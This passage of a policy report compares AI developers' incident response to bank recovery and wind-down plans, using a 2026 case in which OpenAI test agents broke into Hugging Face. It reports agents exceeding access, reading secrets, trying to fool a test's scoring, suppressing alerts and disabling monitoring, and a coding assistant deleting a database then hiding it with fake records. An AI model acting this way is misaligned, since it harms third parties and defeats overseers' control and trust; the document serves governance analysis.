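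Under the EU's deadlines for banks, the June 27 alert would have reached senior management by Monday, June 29, and a supervisor by June 30, before the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. Management might also have let the test continue, but it would have had time to ask what other teams had seen. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a shorter post the same day that they "should have".

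### From the break-in to the shutdown

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face, which had already contained the intrusion, disclosed it without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Friday 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
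| Sunday 19 | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems led it to the agents, and it began stopping the test |
| Monday 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running again |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| Thursday 23 | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work using the main model's family, and the company locked away the weights |
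| Saturday 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| Wednesday 29 | OpenAI shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed |

KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and stopped it days before OpenAI made the connection. When OpenAI (2026) announced its role, it said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That is true of the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned later events on OpenAI's own computers, and OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face while investigating them.

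The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. in California, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. The model responsible came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model, but OpenAI had trained it differently. It was not the main model in the break-in. OpenAI described what happened on its own systems at a security conference in early August and gave more detail in its report of August 26.

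The version that OpenAI found on July 29 suggests that the company had no complete list of where the model was running. A bank that left a subsidiary out of its resolution plan would have a similar problem.

Hugging Face, the victim, also needed a fallback when it tried to analyse the attack. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests because they contained real attack code, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams. A developer could arrange such access in advance for anyone its models might harm.

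### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

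The break-in was one of the reasons for OpenAI's slowdown. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also had early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability, so it is hard to say how long it would have paused for the break-in alone.

Work could resume only if it met new requirements for isolation from the internet and other systems. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the break-in, OpenAI also required automated monitoring of their actions and written reasoning in any training or test that used tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Outside experts put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

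### What METR was able to check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. OpenAI had first said they were trying to get the test's answers.

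METR did not examine OpenAI's response. The agreed scope of its report ended on July 13 and excluded later events on OpenAI's computers, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

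The public record of the response is mostly OpenAI's own account, although CrowdStrike, a security firm OpenAI engaged, checked some of the key findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether clearer limits might have prevented the attack.

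### California's lawsuit

State officials soon wanted more than a voluntary report. In a letter of August 4, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), several states demanded an explanation from OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that they also told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in.

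California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that it misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the incident "entirely foreseeable", whereas OpenAI had called it unprecedented. The missed warnings support the state on this point. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, but by July 5 it knew that its agents could take over a system they were only supposed to use.

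The two sides may also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. These figures don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

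OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers had reported incidents, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own.

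### Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute

Anthropic began checking its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents mainly to faults in the test setup. A month later, the company put more weight on the models' own behaviour, including a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

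The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. In 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including a failed attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI had no evidence of real-world harm, according to its *Incident Report*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to the discovery | An alert about its own systems | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | An alert about unusual data transfers |
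| Time from the first harm or attempt to discovery | 9 days | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Time to stop the tests | Began after 5.5 hours | Same day | Within about an hour |
| Affected parties told | July 20 | July 27 | Before August 4 |
| Public told | July 21 | July 30 | August 4 |

AISI was the fastest to respond, partly because the evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. It also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, the same day, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

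Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another organisation. It would not say more about what the model had done, according to WUWM (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's monitoring and how the company authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

### One testing firm, two developers

Anthropic's three incidents and Meta's all happened in tests run with the same outside firm, Irregular, and in each case the test environment had internet access that the developer had not intended. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The same fault therefore affected at least four organisations through two competing developers.

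Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27, nine days before Meta's disclosure. Neither developer has said when Irregular warned its other clients. One developer's plan would not reveal that other developers depend on the same tester, just as a bank's recovery plan doesn't show that the bank's likely buyer is also counting on a sale. An authority that collected every developer's list of outside testers could see which firms several developers used.

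The other two incidents had different immediate causes. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in software, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all turned off some of the safeguards that protect public models, to measure what the models could do. None of them had a monitor that could stop a test in progress. AISI noted that its choices had been common practice, so fixing Irregular's setup would have removed only one of the shared weaknesses.

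### Compared with a bank's plan

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but the company does not say whether anyone consulted it in June. This table compares OpenAI's response with the steps a European bank would follow.

| Step | OpenAI in June and July | OpenAI by the end of August | Missing from its public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset trigger | Alerts, with no known rule for when to stop | Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | The full list of severity levels |
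| Named decision-maker | On-call staff | Staff who receive a severe alert can end the test; OpenAI was clarifying who could approve a restart | Who holds the final decision |
| Prepared option | Take a service offline or block a test | Tools to stop tests across the company, still in development | How long a complete stop would take |
| Notice to an authority | Briefings for a safety committee of the board | A promise to share the technical report with authorities | Whether it filed a formal incident report, and when |
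| Rule for resuming | Tests restarted two days after the July 5 incident | Separate security checks for each kind of work | The evidence needed to start the largest training run |

The 30-minute rule is the biggest improvement. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but they now need a reason to let a test continue. This is stricter than the European rule for banks, which leaves them free to wait. The stricter rule makes sense for developers because they can restart a paused test the next day.

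The rule works only if an alert reaches someone. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different incident. According to Boone, California's complaint also cites an October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

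AI developers were largely free to decide whether to notify the government. OpenAI told the White House in August that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's account of the July response lists the companies it contacted, but no regulator. California's reporting law may not have required a report, since nobody was hurt.

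Anthropic had stopped and restarted work before the July incidents. In February, after a model began gaming its rewards, it went back to an earlier saved version and discarded three days of training. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. After the July incidents, it paused some higher-risk training, as well as outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the outside tests resumed under new rules that require testers to check that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens.

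Both companies decided for themselves when they had done enough to resume. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered OpenAI's pause a good sign and argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees they will. Unlike a bank, neither company has a supervisor that can challenge its decision.

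## What would an AI developer's recovery and wind-down plan contain?

An AI developer's recovery plan would contain warning indicators, a chain of people who must make decisions within set time limits, a list of possible corrections, and tested substitutes for the services that depend on its model. A wind-down plan would specify who holds the weights if the company fails and who pays to keep them safe. Nobody appears to have published a complete plan of this kind.

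Published work covers some parts of such a plan. O'Brien and colleagues list ways to correct a deployed model. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning signs that people are losing control of AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) outlines emergency plans for models that a company uses only internally. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) examines how financial firms could keep working if an AI supplier failed them. The rest of the plan below is an illustration based on the bank template, with invented numbers.

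| Part of the plan | Bank counterpart | Basis for the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Recovery indicators | Published list for loss of control; invented additions for other dangers; invented thresholds |
| Escalation chain | Board within one business day, supervisor within another | Invented, starting from OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
| Options | Recovery options and recovery capacity | Published list of corrections; invented effects and delays |
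| Substitutes for essential services | Continuity of critical operations | Published proposals; invented details |
| Drills | Dry runs | Bank practice, adapted |
| Plan for internal models | No direct counterpart | Published outline |
| Custody, funding and deletion | Resolution plan | Invented |

### Warning signs and thresholds

The first seven indicators in this table come from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The last three are invented, and were added because a model can be dangerous while doing what its user asks. All the thresholds are invented too.

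| Indicator | What the developer would look for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Written reasoning that is missing or doesn't match what the model did | One confirmed case in a model that customers use |
| Manipulation | Answers that exploit vulnerable users | Three confirmed cases in 30 days |
| Deception | Different behaviour in tests and in real use | A gap of 5 percentage points on the same questions |
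| Self-preservation | Interference with a shutdown or a correction | One confirmed attempt |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections or requests for permissions | One connection outside the permitted list |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | Good results in training but bad ones in new situations | Success on unfamiliar tasks 10 points below training |
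| Drift | Safety behaviour that weakens over time | Refusals of a fixed set of dangerous requests fall by 2 points |
| Help with weapons | Answers that specialists judge dangerous | One answer that two specialists agree gives serious help |
| Loss of weights | Unexplained copying or transfers | One case |
| Dependence | Essential customers without a tested substitute | More than 5% of them |

Dependence does no harm by itself, but it makes a shutdown more disruptive, much as a large share of uninsured deposits makes a bank run more dangerous. Dependence builds up over months, so the developer has time to act on it.

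Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels from 0 to 5, but describe them in words. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real products. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, and measurable harm.

These descriptions leave a lot of room for disagreement. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. The paper links this kind of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming, which would count as three indicators, but it also calls the incident isolated and quickly contained. One manager could therefore rate it Level 2 and another Level 4. A numerical threshold can be badly chosen, but both managers would know whether the model had crossed it.

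Level 4 would also be a poor point to start acting. The paper warns that by then the systems may already be in use at scale, and people may have too little time to contain them. A developer that waited for Level 4 would be like a bank that set its capital threshold at the legal minimum. Several thresholds in the table are therefore set at a single confirmed case.

### Who decides, and by when

A European bank's deadline of one business day would be too slow for an AI developer. The developer's escalation chain needs to work at night and on weekends, and each person in it needs a deputy who takes over if they don't answer within 15 minutes.

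| Time since the alarm | Who decides | What they can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | On-call staff | Filter answers, block accounts, stop a test |
| 2 hours | Incident lead | Restrict or shut down any model |
| 4 hours | Chief executive and two directors | Confirm or change the restrictions, with written reasons |
| 24 hours | Full board | Approve a plan for restoring the service, after telling the authorities |

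If nobody makes a decision, a bank carries on as before, but under the invented plan the restriction stays until someone with authority lifts it. This applies the principle of OpenAI's 30-minute rule to models that customers use.

The incident lead must be able to shut a model down without asking the chief executive. Otherwise the plan depends on reaching the chief executive, who may hesitate because they have the most to explain to investors.

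### What the options add up to

Suppose an invented developer has 50 million users and thousands of business customers. They include 300 hospitals, which use its model to summarise patients' notes and translate for patients. The plan might estimate its options for a weapons problem like this:

| Option | Delay | Dangerous answers it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the accounts involved | 10 minutes | 10% | Almost none |
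| Filter out the whole subject | 30 minutes | 80% | Students and researchers lose a useful tool |
| Admit only approved customers | 1 hour | 95% | Nearly all users lose the model |
| Return to the previous model | 5 hours to test it, then up to 24 to move everyone | All, if the older model can't give such help | Applications lose features |
| Move hospitals to a rival's model | 1 day if they have practised, weeks if not | All from these customers, if the rival's model is safe | Errors while staff adjust |
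| Retrain the model | Weeks | Unknown until tested | Computing, and a long interruption |
| Shut the model down | 15 minutes | All from the developer's own servers | Every service that uses it stops |

As with a bank's recovery capacity, the developer can't add these figures up. The filter lets 20% of dangerous answers through, and limiting access to approved customers lets 5% through. If the two measures fail independently, 20% × 5%, or 1%, will get past both. But people clever enough to beat the filter may also be able to steal an approved customer's password. In the worst case, everyone who gets around the access limit also beats the filter, and 5% of dangerous answers still get through.

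If people would otherwise get 100 dangerous answers a day, the two measures together would leave between one and five. Even one might be enough to help someone build a weapon, so the plan should state how many dangerous answers would remain as well as the percentage the measures stop.

### A weapons alarm, hour by hour

In this invented scenario, 150 of the 300 hospitals have tested the previous model as a substitute, 50 have tested a rival's model, and 40 have staff who can do the work. The other 60 have nothing ready.

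| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday, 02:00 | An outside researcher reports that a certain way of wording requests gets serious help with a biological weapon |
| 02:30 | On-call staff have reproduced the result, so they start filtering out the whole subject and wake the incident lead |
| 03:00 | The filter is running. Staff find nine dangerous answers in the records, block the six accounts that received them and save the evidence |
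| 04:00 | Two specialists confirm that the answers give serious help. The lead starts limiting access, begins tests of the previous model, and warns rival developers and the government |
| 05:00 | Only approved customers, including the hospitals, can still use the model. The 40 hospitals with trained staff switch to them |
| 06:00 | The chief executive and two directors confirm the restrictions and record their reasons |
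| 09:00 | Tests show that the previous model can't give this kind of help, and users start moving to it |
| 10:00 | The rival finds the same flaw in its own model, so the 50 hospitals that had planned to use it must wait |
| 11:00 | 150 hospitals are using the previous model, and 110 are still using the faulty one |
| 13:00 | Someone with a stolen hospital password gets past the filter and receives a dangerous answer. Staff block the account, and the lead gives hospitals an hour's warning |
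| 14:15 | The faulty model is off. The 110 hospitals write notes by hand and postpone appointments that can wait |
| Sunday, 09:00 | These hospitals finish checking the previous model with their own software and begin using it |

If the specialists had called the alarm false at 04:00, the early steps would only have left users without answers on one subject for about an hour. The decision to keep the model running for hospitals after 04:00 had a more serious consequence. The lead could have turned it off by 04:15, ten hours before it went off, and prevented the tenth dangerous answer. But nobody had yet checked the previous model, so all 260 hospitals without trained staff would have lost the service without warning in the middle of the night.

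The developer could have foreseen this problem. Sixty of its 300 hospitals, or 20%, had no tested substitute, which was four times the limit for the dependence indicator. When the developer breached that limit months earlier, it should have stopped signing up hospitals until more of them had a tested substitute. No correction could have taken back the first nine answers.

### Substitutes with people in them

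The scenario supports O'Brien and colleagues' case for fallbacks, because the developer could have shut the faulty model down sooner if more hospitals had been ready.

British financial regulation offers a way to decide how good each substitute must be. Shelby explains that a firm must identify its important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the most disruption it could tolerate. The firm must also map what each service depends on and show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby argues that firms often check whether an AI system is fair and accurate, but not whether the service would survive without it. The paper proposes ranking AI systems by how critical they are and how easily the firm could replace them.

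A hospital could use the same method. It might tolerate eight hours without summaries of patients' notes, but only ten minutes without translation in its emergency department. It would need a phone interpreter available at all hours, while a few trained clerks could write the missed summaries in the morning.

A time limit alone would miss some failures. Shelby gives the example of a model that scores loan applications for a new kind of customer. It keeps answering on time while its scores become less accurate, so measures of availability show no problem. A hospital should therefore also set an error limit. Staff might check 200 summaries a week and switch to the substitute if more than six contained a serious mistake.

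People also need practice working without the model. If hospital staff did this for one eight-hour shift a month, or about one shift in 90, a hospital that saves $1 million a year by using the model would lose roughly $11,000 of those savings. Keeping the staff is much more expensive. If they cost $200,000 a year, the hospital loses a fifth of its savings, and 300 such hospitals together lose $60 million a year.

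This is a serious objection, since a hospital may never need the substitute and could spend the money on patients. It is strongest for work that the hospital could reasonably delay by a day, and much weaker for emergency translation. The developer also benefits from being able to shut down early, so it could give a discount to essential customers that pass a drill.

A developer can rehearse by actually moving some of its customers to an older model for an hour and then moving them back, whereas a bank can't sell a subsidiary for practice. The developer should sometimes do this without much notice, and sometimes add a complication, such as a rival's model having the same flaw.

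### Models used only inside the company

A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Stix and colleagues propose a "disaster resilience plan" for such models. Governments, companies, outside experts and public AI safety institutes would write it together. It would set out who is responsible in an emergency, what powers they have, and how they could contain the damage. Ideally, a government agency would hold the plan, investigate the cause of an incident and request remedies from the company.

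Under the proposal, the company would write a safety case before using the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Any incident that disproved the safety case or weakened one of its claims would activate the plan. This is a good trigger because people would only have to check whether something had happened that the company had said would not, without measuring how dangerous it was.

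Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for its cybersecurity tests in 2026 that relied on keeping agents off the internet. The unauthorised internet access that one team saw in late May would then have activated the plan about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The proposal is only an outline, with no deadlines or list of corrections. An agency that can only request remedies depends on the company to agree. A full plan would also need a current list of every place the model is running, since OpenAI missed one version for several days in July. If the company's security team relies on the model to find intruders, the team needs another tool before anyone turns the model off.

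Stix and colleagues also suggest holding incident-response exercises before staff get access to an internal model. This is a sensible time for a first drill, because no work depends on the model yet and a failure would only cause a delay.

### Winding down the company

A developer could fix its model and still go bankrupt, for example if customers left and victims sued. Its staff, including the people who guard the weights, might start leaving as soon as they doubted they would be paid. A wind-down plan therefore has to name a custodian for the weights in advance.

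Each of the obvious candidates for holding the weights has a drawback. A government agency could guard them well but might want to use them. A rival developer has the right skills but would gain from studying the weights. A cloud company may already store them, but the bankrupt developer may owe it money. One solution would be an independent trust that rents secure storage and splits the key, so that three of five keyholders must agree to unlock the weights. The trust would need trained staff before the crisis.

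The plan would also need to cover the cost of a wind-down. Suppose essential customers, such as hospitals, need six months to move. Over that time, 80 safety and security staff at $400,000 each per year would cost $16 million, and computing for those customers at $8 million a month would cost $48 million. Storage, lawyers and audits would add $6 million, for a total of $70 million. If customers took nine months to move, the total would be $105 million. The developer should put the higher amount in a trust while it is financially healthy, because creditors may ask a court to reverse a payment made just before bankruptcy. Large US banks use secured support agreements for a similar reason.

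Essential customers would keep using the previous model during those months, provided it was safe. The plan would also cover what happens to everything else the company holds.

| Item | What happens to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the faulty model | The custodian seals one copy and deletes the rest | Investigators may need to reproduce the fault |
| Weights of the previous model | They stay in use until essential customers have moved | Hospitals need time to find a replacement |
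| Dangerous answers | The custodian seals them | They are evidence, but also instructions |
| Records of training, tests and access | The custodian keeps them | They show what the company knew and who could copy the weights |
| Users' conversations | The company deletes them unless a court needs them | A buyer could misuse them |

Keeping even one copy of a dangerous model creates a risk of theft. But if the company deleted every copy, nobody could check its account of what went wrong, and other developers might repeat the mistake. Keeping one sealed copy until a set deletion date, which only a court could postpone, would be a reasonable compromise.

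### Selling weights in a bankruptcy court

US bankruptcy law could easily undo such a plan, because it treats weights as property that can be sold to pay creditors. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that nearly everything a bankrupt company owns goes into its "estate". The company can then sell that property "free and clear", meaning the buyer does not take on old debts and claims. When the guide appeared in June 2026, almost no bankruptcies had tested these rules on AI.

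*AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, includes model weights among the assets that a bankrupt company may have. The paper focuses on companies that rent or adapt another company's model. Such a company may have little to sell, because it often can't transfer its licence without the model owner's consent. The paper excludes companies that both develop and provide their own model, as frontier developers do. A frontier developer's weights would probably be easier to sell, because fewer licences would restrict the sale.

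Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, became the first big test a few months later. It had settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it filed for bankruptcy on October 12 and sought to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets, subject to "higher or otherwise better offers". The words "otherwise better" leave room for considerations other than price, but creditors have a strong incentive to prefer the highest price because they receive the proceeds.

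In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia tried to set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.AI and its users' data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract contained none of the nine and offered the assets "as is". The accounts for sale included more than 21 million in the United States, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

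The opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contract, Character.AI's promises about users' consent and age checks would end when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety afterwards. The contract also required a court order protecting the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, and that the backer was an investment firm, Octave Advisors.

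Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The purchase includes the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court will hold a hearing on both sales on December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expects to complete them around December 31.

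The process has worked fairly well for continuity. Users are due to keep their accounts and characters, and there is a backup bidder in case the sale falls through. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The company says the buyer will maintain its safety and privacy standards, though the buyer's November contract did not require this.

But the buyer still gets the models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, notes that deleting children's chats doesn't remove what a model may have learned from them. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had ordered companies to destroy models. One was a 2022 order requiring WW International and its Kurbo programme to destroy models built with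 data from children under 13. Such an order could conflict with a plan to keep a copy of a model as evidence, so the custodian would need a court's permission.

Character.AI's models were not at the frontier, and the dispute was mainly about privacy. Bankruptcy law provides for a privacy ombudsman, and an official appointed one 13 days before the scheduled auction. But the law doesn't provide for anyone to judge whether a buyer can safely hold a model that helps people build weapons. The government might block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but a domestic buyer could be just as careless.

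A developer could prepare for bankruptcy by putting its model weights in a separate company and using them under a licence. Courts have held that a bankrupt company may be unable to transfer some non-exclusive licences without the owner's consent. This rule is usually bad for creditors, but here it might let the separate company reject an unsafe buyer. Nobody has tested the idea on model weights, and lenders would probably charge more because they couldn't count on selling the developer's most valuable asset.

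### Parts with no counterpart

A bank measures both its losses and its capital in money, so its managers can subtract one from the other. An AI developer has no common measure for its dangers. Fewer dangerous answers can't make up for stolen model weights, and nobody knows how many successful tests would offset one case of deception. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus. Until they do, a plan will have to treat each danger separately, and a regulator won't be able to set one minimum for all of them.

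Substitutes are also less reliable than in banking, where a depositor can move to a sound bank. A rival's model may have the same flaw, as in the scenario. Shelby warns that many firms depend on the same few suppliers and can't see this shared risk from their own position. Developers could reduce the risk by testing one another's models with the same dangerous requests every few months. A new flaw may still affect every model, so the most essential services need a substitute that doesn't use a large AI model.

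No authority can take over a failing AI developer as the FDIC takes over a bank. A bankruptcy court can put a trustee in charge, but the trustee works for the creditors. In Britain, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. Shelby reports that observers expect these to include major AI and cloud companies. Regulators could then supervise the services those companies provide to banks, but could not run the companies.

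Besides legal powers, a bridge company for AI would need engineers who know the model, and most of them would work for the developer that had just failed. The plan would have to include retention contracts for them. In 2023 the FDIC likewise offered the failed banks' employees retention packages to keep its bridge banks running.

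## What would make a developer carry out its plan?

A developer is likely to carry out a plan that harms its business only if breaking the plan would do more harm, or if someone outside the company can force it to act. Most promises AI developers have made so far meet neither condition.

### The commitment problem

A developer can easily promise to withdraw a dangerous model while the model seems safe, but the promise becomes harder to keep once it no longer does. The usual remedy is pre-commitment, which means arranging in advance for the promise to be hard to break. Lawyers have discussed banks' living wills in these terms since at least Feibelman's *Living Wills and Pre-Commitment* (2011). In banking, the authorities also have to follow through, and in 2023 the Swiss authorities chose a merger over the plan they had ready.

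Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its most profitable model that its rivals' models share. The repair would take three months. Withdrawing the model would cost the developer $300 million in lost profit, plus $500 million if rivals kept selling, because some customers would leave for good. If the developer kept selling, it would face a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $4 billion, or $400 million on average. It would also gain $500 million in new business if its rivals withdrew. The accident would do a further $20 billion of damage to other people, which the developer wouldn't pay for.

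| Developer's expected result | Rivals keep selling | Rivals withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws its model | −$800 million | −$300 million |
| Keeps selling | −$400 million | +$100 million |

The developer is $400 million better off if it keeps selling, whatever its rivals do. Each rival can make the same calculation, so all the developers keep selling and expect to lose $400 million each, even though they would lose only $300 million each if they all withdrew.

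Before anyone finds a serious flaw, the developer would like to promise to withdraw its model if one appears. Suppose the promise brings in $200 million of business from cautious customers, and there is a 5% chance that a flaw will appear. Keeping the promise would then cost an extra $400 million, or $20 million on average, so the promise is worth $180 million if customers believe it. But once a flaw appears, the developer already has the $200 million and can save $400 million by breaking its word. Customers who foresee this won't believe the promise. The developer would therefore gain from an arrangement that made breaking the promise cost more than $400 million.

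### Pledges that a company can rewrite

Publishing a threshold lets outsiders see when a company breaks its promise, but the company can still change the threshold. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing would do little good while competitors carried on. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's use of its own safeguards could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

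The companies have a point, since a developer that stops alone may lose its customers to an equally dangerous model. But these exceptions release a company from its promise just when the promise is expensive to keep. A promise to stop if the others stop would be more useful, because all the developers in the example gain by withdrawing together. Someone would have to check whether the others had stopped.

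A company could also make its thresholds harder to rewrite in a crisis. If any change that weakened a threshold took effect only after six months, executives couldn't use it to avoid a decision due that week.

### Boards, contracts and insurers

A board can overrule executives who want to keep selling a model, but it may be unable to enforce its decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. A board that ordered a costly withdrawal could face the same threat, though the OpenAI dispute was not about withdrawing a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences decisions mainly by choosing directors, which is too slow for an emergency.

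Large computing bills make it harder for any board to stop a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They want each developer to name the person who can stop a model, give the date when that power took effect, publish a number that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the stop. A developer could do this alone and at little cost, so it is a good first step, but it would not by itself make the named person use the power.

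A contract could make a developer carry out its plan. The developer in the example might deposit $500 million with a trustee, who would pay it to victims of AI accidents if the developer crossed a published threshold and kept selling. With rivals still in the market, selling would then cost $900 million on average, more than the $800 million cost of withdrawing. The arrangement could fail if the developer's customers could waive it, because those who depend on the model may want it to stay available.

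Ordinary liability insurance could make the problem worse. If an insurer agreed to pay the whole $4 billion, the developer would lose nothing by taking the risk. A policy that excluded accidents occurring after a threshold was crossed would restore the expected loss of $400 million, but withdrawal would still cost twice as much. An insurer could help more before a crisis, by charging less to a developer that had practised a withdrawal.

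Both the deposit and the insurance need an outsider to determine whether the developer has crossed its threshold. In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent access like employees have. These evaluators could look and warn, but not stop anything. Stock exchanges go further and halt trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide during a panic. A developer could likewise agree that crossing its threshold suspends the model until an outside evaluator approves its return.

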